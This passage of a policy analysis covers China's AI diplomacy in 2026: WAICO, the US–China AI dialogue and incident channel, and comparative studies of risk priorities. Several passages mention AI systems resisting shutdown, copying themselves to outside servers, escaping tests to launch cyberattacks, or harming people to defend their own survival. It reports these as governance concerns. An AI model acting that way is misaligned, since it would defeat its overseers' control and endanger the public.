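Technical standards could still matter for safety. If WAICO's members adopted a common way to grade AI agents, for instance, a hospital in Tanzania could use an assessment done in Shanghai. But Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, so joint standards for dangerous capabilities are unlikely to come first.

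Observers disagree about what China wants from WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said every nation needs a seat at the table. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told PBS that WAICO could be China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China described it as an attempt to compete with the United States over global governance and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI.

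These explanations are compatible. A country that can't afford American models may benefit greatly from cheap Chinese ones, and China would gain customers and influence. Schaefer noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, and she wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed in this one. The eight signatories that joined later added more to the number of members than to their variety.

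### The talks with the United States in 2026

Direct talks on AI safety between the Chinese and US governments stopped for two years after the Geneva meeting and resumed because of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

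China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry did not say what they discussed. The round also covered tariffs and investment. Including AI in trade talks brings it to the attention of senior officials, but a dispute over tariffs could now delay talks on AI safety.

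Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published their accounts on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while China called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China said "in" November.

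Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines far smarter than people. The Chinese text doesn't use the new term, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Chinese officials afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent, by contrast, spoke mostly about danger in a speech on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. He said the channel would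 let either side quickly warn the other of a serious incident. He also hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("US Treasury secretary: the US and China start a new round of AI dialogue").

A week later, the next round had still not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. By early December, neither side appeared to have announced that the November round had happened.

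Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific economic summit, and their governments' accounts differ more than those of September. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that both countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. This was Xi's proposal, not an agreement, and the only new joint step Xinhua reports is an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

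The American side reported much more. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which he called very important. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and said Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

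The scope of the military agreement is unclear even from Bessent's description of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two. "Involving" a human is also a weaker requirement than human control, since a person who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved but has little control.

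China probably had little difficulty with the principle, because its 2021 position paper said that weapons must be under human control. China's silence about the agreement might mean that Bessent overstated it, or only that Xinhua's report was short. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to treat the agreement Bessent described as an American account of a conversation than as a Chinese commitment.

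The circumstances of the meeting also limited what the two leaders could agree on. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained unresolved despite the warmth between the two men. Trump also opposes global rules on AI, as Euronews reported on the day of the meeting in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His opposition leaves room for bilateral understandings, but not much for the UN-centred system that China says it wants.

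### What China stayed out of

China attended the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. The statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration because the ministers discussed setting thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe. The Chinese company Zhipu promised to set such thresholds in connection with the same summit, so it went further than its government would. Later that year, China declined to endorse a "blueprint for action" on military AI, which about 60 countries supported at another meeting in Seoul.

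In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Neither China nor the United States signed. Because only six governments signed, China's absence alone is weak evidence of its position.

Chinese officials don't seem to have given detailed public reasons for any of these decisions. One possible reason is their general position that global rules should come from the UN, where developing countries have a voice, and not from small groups. That would explain China's decision on the Paris Call fairly well, but not why it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also came from a selective meeting outside the UN.

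Whether China signs a text may depend more on its content than on the forum. In these cases, China signed general warnings and stayed out of texts that asked for thresholds, outside tests or limits on military use. But it then accepted an incident channel with the United States, which is similar to the shared alerts in the Paris Call. Perhaps China is more willing to accept such duties from an equal, in a deal it helped to write, but there are too few cases to be confident about this.

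### What China says abroad and at home

Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026 is the best text for comparing China's foreign and domestic language, because he was addressing both audiences. He made four points in the version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The point about risk could have come from a domestic document. The other three are about open innovation, respect between civilisations, and a larger role for the UN and the Global South. Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice" if poor countries are left without AI.

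Political content takes up much of China's domestic AI rules but is almost absent from its diplomacy, which doesn't require foreign governments to protect "core socialist values". The nearest equivalent is an appeal to cultural diversity. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina quotes Xi as saying that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations", and notes that a CAC initiative on AI agents, released around the same time, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". The CAC, which lists 31 risks for Chinese chatbots to avoid, is therefore telling other countries that they may choose their own rules. This courtesy also protects China's rules from foreign criticism.

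Costigan doubts that Beijing would keep to that principle when its own politics are at stake. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own government data and in its own script, and she finds it hard to imagine China supporting the project.

The diplomatic texts differ most from the domestic ones on who has to do what, and by when.

| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
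|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Countries and developers in general | Test AI according to its level of risk | None |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Nobody in particular | Recognise one another's tests, share threat information, prepare for emergencies | None |
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026, on risk | "We" | Set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response | None |
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026, on aid | China | Offer 5,000 training places, and give 30 countries an AI weather-warning system | Five years |
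| US–China agreement, September 2026 | The two governments | Hold talks and open a channel for incidents | November 2026 for the next talks |

China's diplomacy has used the vocabulary of risk management since 2021, and by 2025 this included quite specific measures. But outsiders could check only the aid in Xi's speech. In 2031 they will be able to check whether China provided 5,000 training places, but not whether early warning was set up, because the speech assigns that task to an unspecified "we".

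Some of this is normal, because a head of state can promise his own country's money but can't assign tasks to other governments. But China chose to attach numbers to training places and not to safety tests. It could, for example, have promised to publish test results for ten Chinese models a year.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech, but Xi now gives it a prominent place. She suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China needs to engage with other countries' worries if it wants to lead. On this view, foreign audiences are one reason the language of risk has become more serious, though Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

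The incident channel with the United States comes closest to practical risk management, since two named parties have a task to carry out. But "incident" has no public definition, and Chinese officials could warn Washington that a model had escaped from a test only if its developer had told them. The channel therefore depends on a broader duty for developers to report incidents, which China's domestic rules still lack.

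## On which risks could China and other countries work together?

The United States and China will find it easier to define an "AI incident" if officials and experts in both countries already describe the same dangers. Two studies have compared what each side wrote.

### What the comparisons found

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, analyses 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024: government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in the original language. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk it described, the remedy it proposed, or both.

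Two authors separately rated the level of agreement on each subject, then discussed their ratings until they reached the same one. They called agreement "strong" if most or all of the material matched, "moderate" if it overlapped in part but also differed in important ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. They didn't report how often their initial ratings matched.

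| Agreement | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, systems nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing and registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data and computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

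The strong agreement is on the least controversial subjects, such as making AI reliable. The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities covers widely varying levels of agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, but little Chinese concern about AI that persuades people, and much less discussion of self-copying models in China than in the United States.

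China and the United States both wanted developers to test models before and after release, but for different things. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could already find online. A model that refuses to name a banned chemical but helps a user fix a failed laboratory procedure could pass CAICT's kind of test and fail the American kind.

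Siddiqui and colleagues excluded think-tank reports, court decisions, international declarations and anything from a province, city or American state, so California's rules are missing. They used 13 documents from Chinese companies but only three from American ones. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the US executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese documents predate all three editions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, so a repeat of the study would probably find more Chinese concern about weapons and loss of control. However, TC260 removed a mention of AI-made chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of its safety requirements for generative AI.

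Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked only at extreme risks. They searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险), kept public statements that acknowledged such risks, and did much the same for the United States. They found a paper by Peking University computer scientists who expected an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe by default. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University warned that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". In the United States, Representative Beyer told an interviewer that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction deserved attention.

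Wasil and Durgin selected statements that took the risk seriously, so their collection shows that such concern exists in both countries. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how common the concern is. China had no counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes when they wrote, but it now has CnAISDA. Discussion of an "intelligence explosion" has also spread from a university paper to the Party's theory journal. The American government's direction is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants talks on testing advanced models, but according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

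### Does concrete language make cooperation easier?

Officials who disagree about what "people-centred" AI should value might still agree that a model shouldn't copy itself to someone else's server. They can compare test scores, thresholds and incident reports without first agreeing on why the results matter. On this argument, China's shift towards practical risk management makes diplomacy easier. In Caixin in November 2026, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

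Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate agreement on seven of eight risks but on only seven of 12 governance approaches, which is a problem for this argument. Agreement was weak on both risk assessments and disclosure, on which the argument relies most. In diplomacy, China has similarly signed general warnings but has not joined texts that called for thresholds. Vague language is easy to sign because each government can interpret it in its own way.

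Vague agreements are hard to use. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the two countries cannot coordinate if they define "major risk" differently. It proposed starting with a shared way to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

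Specific agreements are probably harder to reach than vague ones but more useful, though only if both sides are specific about the same risk. The 90% pass mark for Chinese chatbots is very specific, but an American official couldn't use it to assess risks from pathogens.

Even a shared test needs shared details. British and American testers saw the Chinese model Kimi K3 complete a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. Suppose that both governments agreed to report any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and that this model's true success rate is 10%. The chance that a second laboratory would see at least one success is:

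1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

An honest Chinese laboratory would find nothing to report about a third of the time, and American officials might suspect it of hiding the result. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.5%. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the number of attempts and on how much time, computing power and human help the model gets.

### Four areas where the texts overlap

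| Area | Chinese texts | Foreign texts | What each side would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse by non-state groups | Framework 2.0 on extremists and terrorists | A 2024 plan by four US senators on extreme AI risks | How it filters training data, measures a model's help to an attacker and sets thresholds |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Framework 3.0 on AI and cybersecurity | British and American tests of Kimi K3 | Attack records, software flaws and how well its models can hack |
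| Loss of control | Framework 3.0 on shutdown and escape; Xi's "always under human control" | Bletchley Declaration | That a model escaped, when and by what route |
| Technical standards | Labelling standard; the Framework's five risk levels | The US standards agency's AI risk framework; EU AI Act | Mostly test methods and file formats |

**Weapons.** Neither the US nor the Chinese government gains if a terrorist group uses AI to make a pathogen, and an epidemic would not stop at the border. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast interview, R. David Edelman drew on seven years of unofficial US–China talks and discussed a shared concern about biological and cyber risks from AI. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test AI for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state groups.

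Each side could and should keep its test questions secret, because a good list of questions about making a pathogen would help an attacker. Testing methods are safer to share. China might benefit from sharing them, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for biological and chemical weapons were inconclusive.

Open models are the likely obstacle to cooperation. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights, but preventing theft doesn't help when a developer gives the weights away. A common limit on releasing dangerous models would mainly affect Chinese companies, whose strongest models are often open. At least one of them, Z.AI, might accept such a limit, since it has advised setting a lower danger threshold for open models.

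Criminals using AI for cyberattacks threaten hospitals and banks in both China and the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the American side wanted to discuss joint monitoring of attacks directed by AI and suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

This is a much harder subject than pathogens because both governments hack. Spies can use a flaw in the other country's power grid, and a government that reported how its model had found such a flaw would reveal either a way to attack the other country or a weakness in its own systems. The companies that would have to share information are also in a dispute. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six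 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless.

A narrower arrangement might work for cyberattacks that AI agents carry out without anyone ordering them. For example, an American electricity company might trace an attack to servers in Guizhou. If Chinese officials can quickly explain that an agent escaped from a test there and list the addresses to block, the US government is less likely to treat the attack as an act of war. But a government could also use this explanation to disguise its own attack. Any government that offered it would have to hand over records of what the agent did to be believed, and those records might reveal things it wants to hide.

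China and other countries could work together to prevent **loss of control**, since an escaped model could harm its maker's country as easily as any other, and no government benefits from a system that nobody controls. Chinese and foreign texts are also unusually similar on this risk. Wasil and Durgin record that in 2023, scientists from China and other countries, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. In 2026, TC260 described models that had already resisted shutdown.

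Reporting an escape would be embarrassing and could reveal to a rival how capable an unreleased model is, so a useful agreement would have to reduce each side's temptation to stay silent. Yuyuan Tantian wanted rules on which events to report, how quickly and with what information, plus some consequence for failing to report. That consequence goes further than the official texts, since neither government has publicly promised a penalty for silence.

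The terms are still unsettled. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, wrote in September that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security.

Wang also retold a CNN report that shows how hard it is to define an incident. In spring 2026, an American military analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to intercept the ship before a senior analyst found the mistake. Wang suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, mainly because the report appeared two days before the September talks. The timing is weak evidence, since the two presidents had agreed on an AI dialogue in May. But a definition limited to weapons, hacking and escape would leave this case out, because no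 model escaped and no terrorist misused one.

**Technical standards.** Companies that sell AI in several countries would save money if one set of tests satisfied several regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization or in new ones. They would limit these talks to the safety of commercial products and exclude national security. They also suggest that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that works on marking the origin of digital content, consider involving Chinese companies.

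This is probably the easiest of the four areas for cooperation, because companies would reveal few secrets, but it would also do the least to prevent a catastrophe. Matching the texts is still difficult. The EU sorts AI into four tiers of risk and TC260 into five levels. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, cites a study that classed 18% of more than 100 AI systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk under the EU's scheme, but could not place the other 40%. A table that converts Chinese grades into European ones won't be very reliable if specialists can't place so many systems in one scheme.

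### Objections and replies

A joint list of "AI safety incidents" could mean different things in Beijing and Washington, because *anquan* covers political control as well as safety. State Security Minister Chen Yixin listed political rumour first among the dangers in his essay. A Chinese official might sincerely report a deepfake of a Party leader as a serious incident and ask for help finding its maker, who could be a dissident in New York. American officials would have to refuse, and critics would accuse them of legitimising censorship just by discussing the request.

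Negotiators could avoid much of this trouble by listing events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, instead of using the word "safety". The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons took this approach. It covered a single decision, so neither president had to accept the other's idea of safety.

Disagreement over export controls is harder to resolve by changing definitions. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists them as a supply-chain risk in the same catalogue as models that resist shutdown. An American negotiator who accepted that catalogue as a starting point would be accepting that American policy is an AI risk. So far, the two governments have still been able to talk. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip controls stayed out of the September discussion of the alert system. That separation may not last, as analysts in CNA's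 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count November's chip curbs among the tests of the two countries' fragile détente.

Chen's essay raises a related problem because it names American models as threats. His ministry would presumably want a say in anything China told the United States about cyberattacks, and might well, with some reason, see a joint test as an opportunity for American spies. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who know very little about either.

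Countries could protect their secrets by practising on a model that they all already have. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so British, American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on it and compare their results. They would learn how well the others test, but nothing about unreleased models. The exercise would be somewhat one-sided, because foreign institutes can examine China's open models in detail, while Chinese institutes can't download the best American models. China might reasonably ask for access to an American model in return.

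Lack of authority is at least as serious a problem. The Chinese scientists who are keenest to cooperate can't commit the state, and CnAISDA has no power over developers. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who met Bessent in September, has far more authority, but his field is the economy. Bessent, a treasury secretary, isn't an AI specialist either. Scientists could sensibly draft the definitions and tests, and officials could then adopt them. Siddiqui and colleagues take the unofficial talks as evidence that the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for and on some red lines.

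Sheehan and Singer concluded that edition 2.0 of the Framework did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement, so foreign officials shouldn't read it as an offer of one.

Hotlines also have a poor record. Lim and Kok note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Thorbecke adds that China declined a Pentagon call during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and that a hotline only helps after something has gone wrong. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan. Direct exchange would be faster, but companies would have to tell competitors about their own failures.

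The September summit may improve the odds a little. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If officials use that line regularly for small matters, they may be more likely to answer it during a serious AI incident.

Countries that distrust each other can still make narrow agreements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require "strategic mutual trust", only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, even though the two countries didn't share values. The comparison is limited because each of those governments controlled its own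 warheads, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and some of them give it away.
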